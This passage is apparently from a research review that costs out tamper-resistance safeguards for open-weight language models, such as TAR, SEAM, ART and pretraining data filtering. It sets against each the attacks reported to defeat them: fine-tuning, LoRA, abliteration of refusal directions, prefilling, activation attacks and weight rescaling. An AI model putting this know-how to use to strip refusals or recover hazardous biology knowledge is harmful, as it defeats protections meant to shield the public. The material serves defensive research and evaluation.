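Qi and colleagues measured the compute of similar attacks, so the costs to both sides can be estimated. A 1,000-step attack with 64 sequences per batch took about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. At that rate, TAR's 60,000 steps take 5.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. At 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second and $3 per GPU-hour, the developer spends about 150 GPU-hours, or $450, and a 500-step attack costs $3.70. The attack is cheap partly because the sequences are short, about 300 tokens each. The developer's actual cost was probably higher, since the TAR team trained on eight Nvidia A100s, an older processor, and had to move data in and out of GPU memory during training.

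Any company that can train a language model can afford $450, and it could spend $45,000 if that reliably made the attack a hundred times as expensive.

### What the safeguard withstood

| WMDP subject | TAR before attack | TAR after attack (average) | No safeguard | General accuracy, without TAR → with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 28.1% | 35.2% | 70.5% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 28.4% | 27.1% | 47.8% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
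| Cybersecurity | 23.6% | 28.6% | 46.4% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

In biology, the average attack restored 17 percent of what the safeguard had removed, compared with 86 percent for RMU and 77 percent for LLMU. In one comparison, the LLMU-protected model gave way in under 20 steps, while the attacker's loss on the TAR model stayed high for all 1,000. (An attacker cost multiplier in the strict sense doesn't exist here, because the unprotected model already has the knowledge and recovering it takes no compute.)

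Some attacks did much better than the average. Tamirisa and colleagues report that protection varied against LoRA and against some learning rates that the simulated attacks hadn't covered. An earlier version of the safeguard was also weak against attacks that combined hazardous and harmless text, with biology accuracy at 58.7 percent afterward. Adding a similar attack to the training simulations lowered that figure to 29.7 percent, and lowered the average over all 26 attacks from 44.9 to 35.2 percent. Tamirisa and colleagues present the improvement as evidence that developers can patch specific weaknesses. It also suggests that TAR protects best against attacks the developer thought to simulate, and an attacker can choose a different one.

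General accuracy fell by 12.6 percentage points in the biology version, and more than half of that drop came from Random Mapping, before any simulated attacks. Raising the weight λ₁ from 1 to 4 lowered biology accuracy after an attack from 39.9 to 35.2 percent, but also lowered general accuracy from 62.5 to 54.7 percent. Raising λ₁ takes no extra compute, so the developer gained this resistance only by giving up general ability.

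TAR may work partly by making an attack damage the model. When biology accuracy stayed low after an attack, general accuracy was low as well. In a version trained without Random Mapping, attacks meant to restore biology knowledge reduced biology accuracy from 47.3 to 35.5 percent. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this damage acceptable because they see keeping the model usable as the attacker's responsibility. However, honest users can also damage the model if their training data happens to contain some of the restricted material. Fine-tuning on unrelated text worked normally. Training on economics raised economics accuracy from 59.7 to 64.7 percent and left biology accuracy near 30 percent.

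### The ratio for refusals

TAR can also make a model's refusals resistant to tampering. In this case, the simulated attack trains the model to comply with harmful requests, and the tamper-resistance loss is the direct preference optimization loss, which is low when the attacked model still tends to refuse. Training this safeguard took 100 rounds of 64 simulated attack steps, or 6,400 steps in total. Most of the test attacks made ten passes over 541 harmful conversations in batches of 32, or 170 steps.

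- D / compute of one test attack, in steps = 6,400 / 170 ≈ 38
- D / compute of one test attack, in training examples = 409,600 / 5,410 ≈ 76

The second figure is better because the developer's batches were twice as large. Despite this compute, the safeguard added little protection. After tampering, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 72.5 percent for the model with ordinary refusal training. If a 63.9 percent success rate counts as recovery, 76 is a minimum, since a shorter attack might have reached the same rate.

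Before any tampering, the TAR model gave harmful answers in 31.4 percent of attempts, compared with 14.7 percent for the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, from 8.1 to 6.3.

### Longer simulated attacks

The best evidence that more training compute increases resistance comes from an experiment that varied the length of the inner loop. Tamirisa and colleagues trained versions of the biosecurity safeguard with simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, then attacked each version for 1,000 steps on biology text not used in training. The attacker's loss plateaued before falling in every case, and the plateau was higher and lasted longer when the simulated attacks had been longer.

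Developers need to know whether the plateau grows in proportion to the length of the simulated attack. D is nearly proportional to that length, since each round runs the whole attack. Proportional growth in the plateau would therefore keep the defender-to-attacker ratio constant. If the plateau grew only with the square root of the length, quadrupling D would double A, and the ratio would double. Tamirisa and colleagues give no numerical plateau lengths or formula, so their experiment supports the claim that longer simulated attacks lengthen the plateau, but doesn't show by how much.

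Five repeats of an attack on the 64-step version, each with the data in a different order, give one usable estimate of resistance per simulated step. The plateau lasted about 500 steps in every run, or about eight steps of reliable resistance per simulated step. Between 500 and 1,000 steps, the results varied from run to run. If the same rate held at every length, the 8-step version would last about 60 steps, and lasting 5,000 steps would require simulated attacks of 640 steps. This would raise the developer's cost from $450 to about $4,500 and the attacker's from $3.70 to $37.

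Extrapolating that far is risky. The longest simulated attack in the experiment had 64 steps, and the first-order approximation omits more of the attacker's path as the path gets longer. The experiment also used only one kind of attack, and a longer plateau against it does not necessarily mean a longer one against LoRA, which the simulations left out.

### The durability tests of December 2024

According to Qi and colleagues, the first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, rather than 500, after tests with 28 attacks. With those numbers, the defender-to-attacker ratio would have been at most 12.

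Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks on the published biosecurity model for 1,000 steps, using the original code but shuffling the data properly. The TAR paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third recovered an accuracy of about 45 percent. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times. The original results fell within the range of their runs, but the best run of every attack exceeded 60 percent, compared with about 70 percent for the unprotected model. The attacks also succeeded more consistently when they replaced the TAR team's training program with a standard one.

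Because these attacks succeeded, their compute gives a minimum value for the ratio. The estimates count only the main operations, so they are approximate.

| 1,000-step attack on TAR | FLOPs | Cost | D / A, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, 32 sequences per batch | 4.4 × 10¹⁷ | $3.70 | 120 |
| Full fine-tuning, 64 sequences per batch | 8.9 × 10¹⁷ | $7.40 | 60 |
| LoRA, 64 sequences per batch | 7.1 × 10¹⁷ | $5.90 | 75 |
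| Full fine-tuning on harmless biology text | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ | $21 | 21 |

These figures are for one run. An attacker who needs five runs to get a good one would pay $18.50 for the first attack in the table. The ratio would drop, but the developer would still have spent $450, about 24 times as much as the attacker.

The attack on harmless text uses the most compute of the four, but it is the most informative about the safeguard. The text came from the biology documents whose content TAR's training was meant to preserve, so it shouldn't have taught the model anything that the safeguard had removed. Accuracy on the hazardous questions largely recovered anyway, and Qi and colleagues conclude that the knowledge was still in the model.

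They also investigated why some attacks failed. Enormous gradients had made the attacker's loss jump in the first few steps, and they suspect that the resulting updates damaged the model. This fits with the low general accuracy that Tamirisa and colleagues saw after failed attacks. A modified attack that avoided the jump usually recovered most of the accuracy and took no more compute than the original. This is unfavorable for the developer, whose 60,000 steps of TAR training seem to have made the start of fine-tuning unstable without slowing it overall. An attacker who knows about the instability can avoid it with no extra compute.

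Qi and colleagues also object to the averaging. Of the original 28 attacks, 20 were variations on fine-tuning with the same biology dataset. Only two used LoRA, which largely broke the safeguard, so the average gave little weight to the most effective attack.

Representation Noising (RepNoise), which trains a model so that its activations on harmful questions resemble random noise, was even cheaper to break. Repeating the published attacks on it took 8.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs (about 7 cents) per run with 1,000 examples and 9.0 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs (about 75 cents) with 10,000. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples also largely restored harmful answers, for at most 35 cents.

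#### The corrections

Tamirisa and colleagues found two faults after the first release. The ordinary text meant to preserve the model's abilities contained a significant amount of the restricted material, which explained why changing the prompt format had been enough to bring out biological knowledge. They cleaned the data and retrained the models. A widely used software library had also overridden their random seeds, so the test attacks presented data only in orders already used to train the safeguard. With proper shuffling, they confirmed that protection at 1,000 steps was unreliable. In the current version of the paper, they claim resistance to hundreds of steps and average three runs of each attack. The correction alone raised the ratio of defender to attacker compute from 12 to about 120.

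The retrained model no longer had the prompt-format problem, but Qi and colleagues found that it often answered basic questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. They also tested it on a wider range of tasks than the original paper covered.

| Test | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | With corrected TAR |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
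| BBH (difficult reasoning) | 56.1% | 24.9% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful requests answered) | 22.2% | 32.2% |

Each score is from the better of two prompt formats. With the other format, the TAR model scored zero on programming. A drop of ten points on MMLU might be tolerable for a model with dangerous capabilities, but nobody would choose to release a general-purpose model that could barely do school mathematics. The $450 figure does not include this loss of capability, which is TAR's main drawback for a developer.

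### SEAM: making the attack destroy the model

If attacks on TAR fail because they damage the model, a developer could aim for that damage directly. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, do this with a method called SEAM. Training compares two gradients, one for learning harmful answers and the other for learning ordinary ones, and pushes them to point in opposite directions:

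- self-destructive loss = cosine similarity of (harmful gradient, ordinary gradient)

When the gradients are exactly opposed, their cosine similarity is −1, and a step toward harmful answers also reduces the model's ordinary competence. SEAM adds one term that raises the model's loss on harmful answers and another that trains it to refuse. Because of the first term, an attacker needs more steps and does more damage along the way.

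Minimizing the self-destructive loss exactly would require second derivatives, which are impractical to compute at this scale. SEAM estimates them by moving the weights slightly and measuring how the two gradients change. Counting the gradient computations in its algorithm gives about six per training step instead of two, consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that the self-destructive term roughly tripled training time.

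They trained Llama-2-7B for 500 steps with 8 examples per batch. Their standard attack ran for 250 steps with 4 examples per batch.

- D / compute of the standard attack = (500 × 8 × 6) / (250 × 4) = 24

On the reported results, SEAM seems to offer a much better tradeoff than TAR. It lowered the model's average score on four general tests only from 51.6 to 50.8 percent. Weak attacks left the model mostly harmless, and the strongest standard attack reduced its general score to below 30 percent, near guessing on some tests. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness score exceeds 10 percent while its general score stays above 30 percent, and they report that no attack in their main comparison met both conditions.

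In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained SEAM on seven categories of harmful content and attacked it with the remaining ones. The weakest of these attacks produced a harmfulness score of 11.7 percent and a general score of 49.7 percent, which just meets their definition. The same attack gave the unprotected model a harmfulness score of 27.1 percent, so SEAM still helped. They also tested several attacks adapted to the defense, but not attacks that pursue a specific harmful task while preserving the model's abilities, which they leave for future work.

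### Attacks that need no training

TAR and SEAM both assume that an attacker will fine-tune the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that a model that refuses a request often already has the relevant knowledge, so an attacker may only have to stop it from refusing. They tested two known techniques that require no gradient computation. Abliteration edits the weights to suppress a direction in the model's activations associated with refusal. Prefilling supplies the opening words of the model's answer.

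Prefilling alone had a small effect on most of the 8-billion-parameter models. Abliteration was far more effective. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after abliteration.

| Benchmark | No added safeguard | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

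Across benchmarks and model sizes, Kuo and colleagues summarize the effect as a rise from below 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent. TAR's HarmBench result is an exception to the starting figure, since that model already answered 29 percent of harmful requests before any attack. Its score after the attack is uncertain because one table in the paper gives 33 percent and a second gives 77 percent for what is described as the same full search. The two tables also differ on AdvBench, with 62 percent in the first and 68 percent in the second.

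The full search tried 96 edited versions of the model and counted a request as successful if any version produced a harmful answer. This overstates how often a single version would succeed. A randomly chosen version of the SEAM model succeeded on only 4 percent of BeaverTails requests. But when Kuo and colleagues used a separate set of requests to choose the most promising versions, one version reached 58 percent and ten together reached 70 percent, close to the 73 percent from all 96. The attack succeeded less often against TAR, reaching 6 percent with one version and 15 percent with ten.

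Kuo and colleagues trained their TAR models with much less compute than the original used. They ran 750 rounds, but with only 4 to 16 simulated steps per round and 8 examples per batch, which amounts to between 1/32 and 1/128 of the simulated training in the biosecurity version. TAR trained at the original scale might resist attacks better. They trained their SEAM models for four times as many steps as Wang and colleagues did, so a shortage of defender compute can't explain the SEAM result.

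A shorter paper, *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion. It tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that had received safety training from the start, and a version of Llama-3.2-1B with a self-destructive safeguard. It tried two kinds of training-free attack, one based on prompts and the other on internal activations, and both substantially increased harmful answers.

### What a cheaper route does to recovery compute

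Only the cheapest known attack counts toward A, whatever its kind:

- A = the smallest of (A by fine-tuning, A by editing the weights, A by prompting, and so on)

A defense that makes only fine-tuning more expensive raises one of these numbers. Once another of them is lower, spending more on the defense no longer raises A and worsens the defender-to-attacker ratio.

Abliteration takes an attacker very little compute. Kuo and colleagues needed to run 256 prompts through the model to find the directions to suppress. Even at 200 tokens per prompt, that takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs on a model with 8 billion parameters, or eight seconds on one GPU. Testing edited versions and generating answers adds more time, probably minutes. If the training examples were also about 200 tokens long, the simulated attacks used 300 to 1,100 times as much compute as running those prompts for their low-compute TAR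 models, and about 4,800 times as much for the original refusal version of TAR.

Whether A has fallen this far depends on which score counts as recovery. On SEAM, abliteration works nearly as well as on the unprotected model and takes the same compute, so the multiplier on attacker compute is close to 1. For TAR on BeaverTails, an attacker can reach a 20 percent success rate in minutes, but must still find another method to reach the unprotected model's 85 percent. Many attackers would settle for the lower rate, because they can rephrase a request and try again.

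These results concern refusals. Kuo and colleagues didn't test the biosecurity version of TAR, which disrupts the model's knowledge as well as its tendency to share it, so suppressing refusal might recover little of that knowledge. The cheapest published way to recover it is still fine-tuning, which costs a few dollars per run.

Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which applies TAR's basic idea to abliteration. During training, the developer simulates abliteration, finds the layer where it most increases the likelihood of harmful answers, and updates the weights to make those answers less likely after abliteration. ART can be added to other safeguards and requires little compute. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it took 1,000 steps, apparently with only 4 examples per batch.

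| Safeguard on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Success of fine-tuning attack | Success of abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

These scores all come from BeaverTails, but from a different automated grader than the earlier ones. That may be why abliteration succeeds against TAR 83 percent of the time here and 26 percent in the first comparison, a gap larger than the effect of any of the defenses. The fine-tuning attack was also mild, since only a tenth of its data was harmful.

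ART alone cut abliteration's success rate by a third and had no effect on fine-tuning attacks. Combining it with TAR gave some protection against both, although abliteration still worked on two requests out of three. On a smaller model, Gemma3-1B, ART lowered abliteration's success rate from 93 to 49 percent, but the model refused 11 percent of harmless requests, up from none.

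## Filtering the pretraining data: Deep Ignorance

TAR, SEAM and circuit breaking all start from a model that has already learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues instead removed documents about dangerous biology from the training data, so that the model would never learn it. Testing this takes a lot of compute, because each version of the filter requires training a new model from scratch.

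It should be harder for an attacker to teach a model missing knowledge than to restore suppressed knowledge. If the model never learned the facts, disturbing a safeguard won't recover them, so the attacker has to find text that contains them and train the model on it until it learns them.

### A keyword list and a classifier

The filter judges whole documents in two stages. The first is a text search for terms on a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms. O'Brien and colleagues built the blocklist by having a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extract terms from 15,231 papers that the makers of WMDP had labeled as hazard-related, then check each term for relevance to biological risk. A document with fewer than two of the terms stays in the training data. More than 90 percent of documents pass at this stage and need no further processing.

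The remaining documents go to the second stage, a small classifier called ModernBERT-Large, which O'Brien and colleagues trained on 198,184 labeled documents. It scores each document and removes those above a threshold. The blocklist alone catches 98 percent of the relevant documents in a labeled test set, but only 44 to 58 percent of what it flags is relevant. Even with the classifier, the filter removes some irrelevant documents. A random sample of removed documents includes a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament that the COVID-19 pandemic cut short and a news story about oil prices.

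O'Brien and colleagues trained their 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of science and instructions, a phase called annealing. The models differ only in their data. The "Strong" filter uses the blocklist alone in both phases. It removes 8.4 percent of web documents and 9.4 percent of annealing documents. The "Weak" filter adds the classifier in the annealing phase, where it removes 5.0 percent of documents. A third version uses both the blocklist and the classifier in both phases.

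| Filter | WMDP biology, options shown | WMDP biology, options hidden | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong (blocklist only) | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak (classifier in annealing) | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The first column uses the 868 questions that other models could not guess from the options. The filtered models score about 25 percent with the options hidden, the same as guessing, but keep at least half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing when the options are shown. Either some knowledge got through the filter or the models are still using test-taking tricks.

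The classifier uses nearly all the filter's compute but doesn't lower the hazardous scores. The blocklist alone gives the lowest average score on the two biology tests, by less than a percentage point. The classifier improves general ability by returning harmless documents to the training data. A developer who uses more compute on this kind of filter therefore gains precision, but these scores give no evidence that an attacker would need more compute as a result.

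### The developer's bill

O'Brien and colleagues itemize the compute for the version with both stages throughout.

| Item | FLOPs | Strong | Weak | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling web documents with Llama 3.3 70B | 4.45 × 10¹⁹ | no | yes | yes |
| Generating synthetic examples | 1.33 × 10²⁰ | no | yes | yes |
| Training the classifier | 6.08 × 10¹⁸ | no | yes | yes |
| Classifying annealing data | 7.77 × 10¹⁸ | no | yes | yes |
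| Classifying web data | 6.92 × 10¹⁹ | no | no | yes |
| Total reported | | none | 1.92 × 10²⁰ | 2.62 × 10²⁰ |
| Share of training compute | | | 0.61% | 0.83% |

About two-thirds of the largest total went to using a large language model to write and label examples for the classifier. A developer does this once and can then reuse the classifier.

The Strong filter needs only the blocklist and a text search. The search runs on ordinary processors, and O'Brien and colleagues leave it out of their compute count because it takes so little. Building the blocklist did take some GPU compute, which the count doesn't list separately. The labeled papers average roughly 6,200 tokens, judging by the size of the fine-tuning set, so having Llama 3.3 70B read 15,231 of them once would take about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Checking the extracted terms would add to that, but the total is probably still below 0.1% of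 training compute.

Filtering accounts for a much larger share of compute when measured in GPU-hours rather than FLOPs. The filtering run used 2,880 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, or 18 percent of the 15,632 that a full training run of 3.14 × 10²² FLOPs took. At $3 per GPU-hour, filtering would cost $8,640. It would cost about $115 if the GPUs processed its FLOPs as fast as they did in pretraining. Better engineering could presumably remove most of the difference.

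### The attacker's bill

The main attack ran for about 10,000 steps and made two passes over the WMDP collection of hazard-related papers. The attack used 305 million tokens, equal to 0.055 percent of the number used in training, and took about 1.26 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

The reported time, 17 hours on two Nvidia H200s, comes to 34 GPU-hours if it covers a single run. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) treats it as the total for all four runs in the experiment, two that updated every weight and two that used LoRA. One run that updates every weight would then take about 10 GPU-hours. The paper's cost estimate for that run is $50, and at $3 per GPU-hour it would be $30. This second reading is more plausible because it implies about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second, much closer to the 5.6 × 10¹⁴ that H100s reached in pretraining. If it is correct,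 estimates based on the slower speed of 10¹⁴ are about 3.5 times too high for both attackers and defenders, so the ratios between them don't change.

The attack did not bring the filtered models up to the unfiltered model's level, so each ratio below is a maximum for this kind of attack.

| What counts as D | D in FLOPs | D/A, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Building the blocklist (estimate) | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1 |
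| Weak filter | 1.92 × 10²⁰ | 15 |
| Both stages throughout | 2.62 × 10²⁰ | 21 |
| Both stages plus the whole training run | 3.17 × 10²² | 2,500 |

(The last ratio drops to about 1,800 if the attack, like the training run, uses 8.32 FLOPs per parameter and token.)

The bottom row applies to a developer who decides to filter after already training a model, and so has to train another. The attacker needs the same compute as if the developer had planned ahead, so the ratio rises by a factor of about 120 only because the developer decided late. The ratio can also fall, since a developer who trains a second model on the same filtered data spends no more compute on protection.

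The unit matters too. In GPU-hours, the filtering run alone cost about 290 times as much as the attack.

D/A would not necessarily fall for larger models, even if filtering took a smaller share of training compute. Suppose a developer trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens and uses the same filter. Classification compute rises with the amount of text, to about 2.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and D falls from 0.83 percent of training compute to 0.04 percent. If 305 million tokens is still the right size for the attack, A rises tenfold with the number of parameters, and D/A is about 18.

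The price of data could change the comparison more than any of this. O'Brien and colleagues concede that their attack is not very large in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to get than compute. Based on what WMDP cost to develop, they guess that comparable fine-tuning data might cost tens of thousands of dollars. If an attacker had to pay $20,000 for it, the attack would cost more than the $8,640 filtering run. However, the developer needs labeled examples of the same material to build the filter, and O'Brien and colleagues got those free from WMDP too. Also, if one attacker shares a dataset, others don't have to assemble their own.

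### How much knowledge came back

O'Brien and colleagues call a model tamper-resistant if its WMDP score stays below the unfiltered model's after the attack. The models trained with the Strong and Weak filters both met that standard throughout the attack's 305 million tokens. They learned some of the material, so their scores rose during the attack, but they ended noticeably below the unfiltered model's, according to the accompanying summary. O'Brien and colleagues show the results only as curves, without final percentages.

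The result is therefore a lower bound on the compute needed for full recovery. The recovery was also partial, and an attacker satisfied with a few more correct answers needed less than the full 10 GPU-hours. The standard slightly favors the filter because the unfiltered model also improved under the same fine-tuning, so a filtered model could in principle pass the unfiltered model's original score and still count as resistant. There was not much accuracy to restore, since even the unfiltered model scored only about 50 percent on the full biology test, compared with 72 percent for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size.

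For comparison, Deep Ignorance applied circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text, to the unfiltered model and ran the same attack. Before the attack, circuit breaking suppressed the multiple-choice scores slightly more than filtering did. A small amount of fine-tuning returned them to the unfiltered model's level. Adding latent adversarial training did not prevent this.

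A second experiment tests the difference between missing and suppressed knowledge more directly. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles unrelated to the hazardous papers. Circuit breaking quickly failed, but the filtered models' scores did not change. This is the paper's best evidence that filtering and circuit breaking leave a model in different states. It also means that an attacker who lacks text on the hazardous biology gains nothing from fine-tuning a filtered model.

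The filtered models did less well against an attack that disturbs their activations without changing the weights. The attack was surprisingly effective on questions with the options shown, where circuit breaking combined with latent adversarial training was a better defense, but the attack failed when the options were hidden. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to this attack and to prompts containing worked examples, and may have helped slightly against fine-tuning.

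O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the filter by teaching the model falsehoods. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers with errors, some subtle and some blatant, and mixed the results into the annealing data. On multiple-choice questions, the models then seemed to learn slightly more slowly under attack, but on other tests the false documents often increased the measured knowledge. The defender's extra work did not clearly make the attack harder.

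### Experiments that reached full recovery

Other researchers have fine-tuned filtered models until they matched unfiltered ones. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text. They then fine-tuned each filtered model on text from PubMed, a database of medical papers, and counted how many tokens it took to match the unfiltered model's loss on other PubMed text.

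Deep Ignorance also tested a stronger defense that uses some of the removed documents. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one step of gradient ascent on medical text, which makes it worse at predicting such text.

| Parameters | Tokens to recover, filtering alone | Tokens to recover, with suppression | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3 times |
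| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 times |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 times |

Recovery takes very little compute when filtering is the only defense. For the largest model, training on 100,000 tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, or two seconds on one GPU at the speed of the H200s above. Those tokens are about 0.0005 percent of the model's training tokens, a hundredth of the share that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood.

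Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of test. A model can predict medical papers better as soon as it picks up their vocabulary and style, but it has to learn particular facts to answer exam questions. Glarou and Jaggi's models were also smaller and had trained on far less text. Still, their result shows that whether similar filtered models are hard to restore can depend on what counts as restored. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also measured loss on medical text and found that removing documents had only a modest advantage over RMU unlearning. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered models needed 1.5 times as many tokens to recover as the unlearned ones.

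Suppression during training looks like a good use of compute relative to the whole training run, but a poor one relative to the compute an attacker needs to undo it. If its batches are as large as the ordinary ones, suppression adds 2 percent to training compute at every model size, and it multiplies the compute an attacker needs by 3 on the smallest model and by 20 on the largest. But Glarou and Jaggi trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so suppression used the equivalent of 45 million tokens on the smallest model and 412 million on the largest. That is about 115 times the tokens needed for recovery on the smallest model and about 200 times on the largest. By this test, an attacker could restore even the best-protected model in well under a minute of GPU time.

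Filtering has also been reversible in models that work on proteins instead of text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* tested models trained without any viral proteins or their close relatives. Fine-tuning on the missing protein families restored almost all of the lost performance. The compute needed increased with model size.

### Zero information, one-step recovery

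If a filter removed every trace of a dangerous subject, it might seem that recovery would have to be slow. Rosati and colleagues prove that this doesn't follow. They define a certificate as a lower bound on recovery time, calculated from some property of the released model, that holds for every attack in a stated family:

- certificate ≤ recovery time of the fastest attack in the family

They examine mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another and is zero when the two are independent. They consider the mutual information between the weights and the removed dataset, and between the model's internal representation and the correct answers. Perfect removal would make both values zero.

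Their counterexample is a model with a single weight, *a*. The input X is either −1 or +1, the correct answer is X, and the model outputs *a* × X.

- released model: a = 0, so the output is always 0
- loss = ½(a − 1)²
- gradient at a = 0 is −1
- after one step of size 1: a = 1 and the loss is 0

The released model was never trained on the harmful data and its output gives no information about the answer, so both measures are zero. But one step of fine-tuning makes the model answer perfectly. Any certificate based only on mutual information must allow for this case, so it can't guarantee that an attacker will need more than one step.

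Recovery is quick here because the input already contains everything the task requires and the model only has to start using it. A language model trained on a lot of ordinary biology may be in a similar position with dangerous biology. In one of Rosati and colleagues' experiments, a small language model with no specific training on two categories of news learned to tell them apart in about 75 steps. A model with random weights still couldn't tell them apart after 1,000. A third model, which had learned the categories and then unlearned them, took about 250 steps, so in this case the suppressed knowledge took longer to restore than the missing knowledge took to learn. But the task was easy, and the first model was much worse than the third on other news categories, so the comparison is not a close parallel to filtering.

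Rosati and colleagues also tested models that O'Brien and colleagues had trained on data filtered with the Strong filter. They fine-tuned the models on 1,173 of the WMDP biology questions for 293 steps and held back 100 questions for testing. Some runs started from rescaled weights, which produce exactly the same outputs as the original weights but respond differently to training. The rescaling requires no data or training and takes a single pass over part of the weights.

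| Starting model | Steps to 60% on training questions (median) | Final accuracy on held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slowly | 225 | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 150 | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn quickly | 125 | 54.0% |

Rescaling erased the filtered model's disadvantage on the training questions and more than half of it on the held-out ones. It also made an unfiltered model look as resistant as a filtered one. Rosati and colleagues call the original resistance an artifact of how the developers happened to represent the model.

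The experiment can't establish that much. An attacker who can speed up the filtered model can presumably speed up the unfiltered one too, and a fair comparison would use the fastest version of each. Rosati and colleagues report no sped-up version of the unfiltered model. They also used one simple training method at one fixed learning rate, and training on exam questions is a different attack from training on 305 million tokens of papers. Elsewhere in the paper, though, they limit the conclusion to these runs and this budget and say that filtering can still slow an attack.

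The 54.0 percent score is the most troubling result for recovery compute. The unfiltered model scored 52.8 percent on the full set of questions before fine-tuning, so the rescaled filtered model may have reached the level that counts as full recovery. If it did, the ratio for the Strong filter would change from at most 1 to at least about 1,800, because the attack takes only about 7 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs at an assumed 150 tokens per question, roughly 1/1,700 of the compute in O'Brien and colleagues' attack. But with only 100 test questions, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, and some of the gain may be skill at answering this kind of question. Repeating the experiment with many more questions and the answer options hidden would show whether the models had learned any biology.

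### Hazardous text in the prompt

A filtered model can still understand dangerous material that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on abstracts of hazard-related papers. The filtered model scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant one. An attacker who only wants answers about a document they already have therefore needs no recovery compute.

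Circuit breaking helped here because it disrupts the model's handling of the subject wherever the information comes from. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering even when the abstract contained the answer. Fine-tuning removed that protection, and none of the defenses withstood fine-tuning combined with text in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right document can also read it, so the model may add little. This argument is more reassuring when the attacker needs one fact from one abstract than when a capable model can read a hundred papers and work out how they fit together.

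A commenter on a post by O'Brien raised a related objection, that a good enough reasoner could reconstruct the missing knowledge from general chemistry, physics and biology. Preventing that would mean removing so much science or reasoning ability that the model would no longer be useful. The 6.9-billion-parameter models are too weak to test this. O'Brien wrote that Anthropic had found similar benefits from filtering, but that OpenAI's negative results were harder to reconcile with those findings. O'Brien called for more public research on how the effect changes with scale.

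### Behavior that needs no special knowledge

Filtering seems to work much less well against behavior such as abuse or willingness to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from a 2025 project by Maini and colleagues, one trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. They fine-tuned both for 1,218 steps on 3,900 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to this fine-tuning than the other, and substantially more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of the unwanted behavior.

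O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of training documents that a filter can find and remove. A tendency to be rude or compliant requires no particular facts, so a model can learn it from a few examples. They caution that the models they tested were small and that larger ones may behave differently. If the explanation is right, a developer worried about biological weapons has reason to pay for a filter, but for one worried about harassment, the same spending would add very little to the compute an attacker needs.

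## Filtering single tokens and confining knowledge to removable weights

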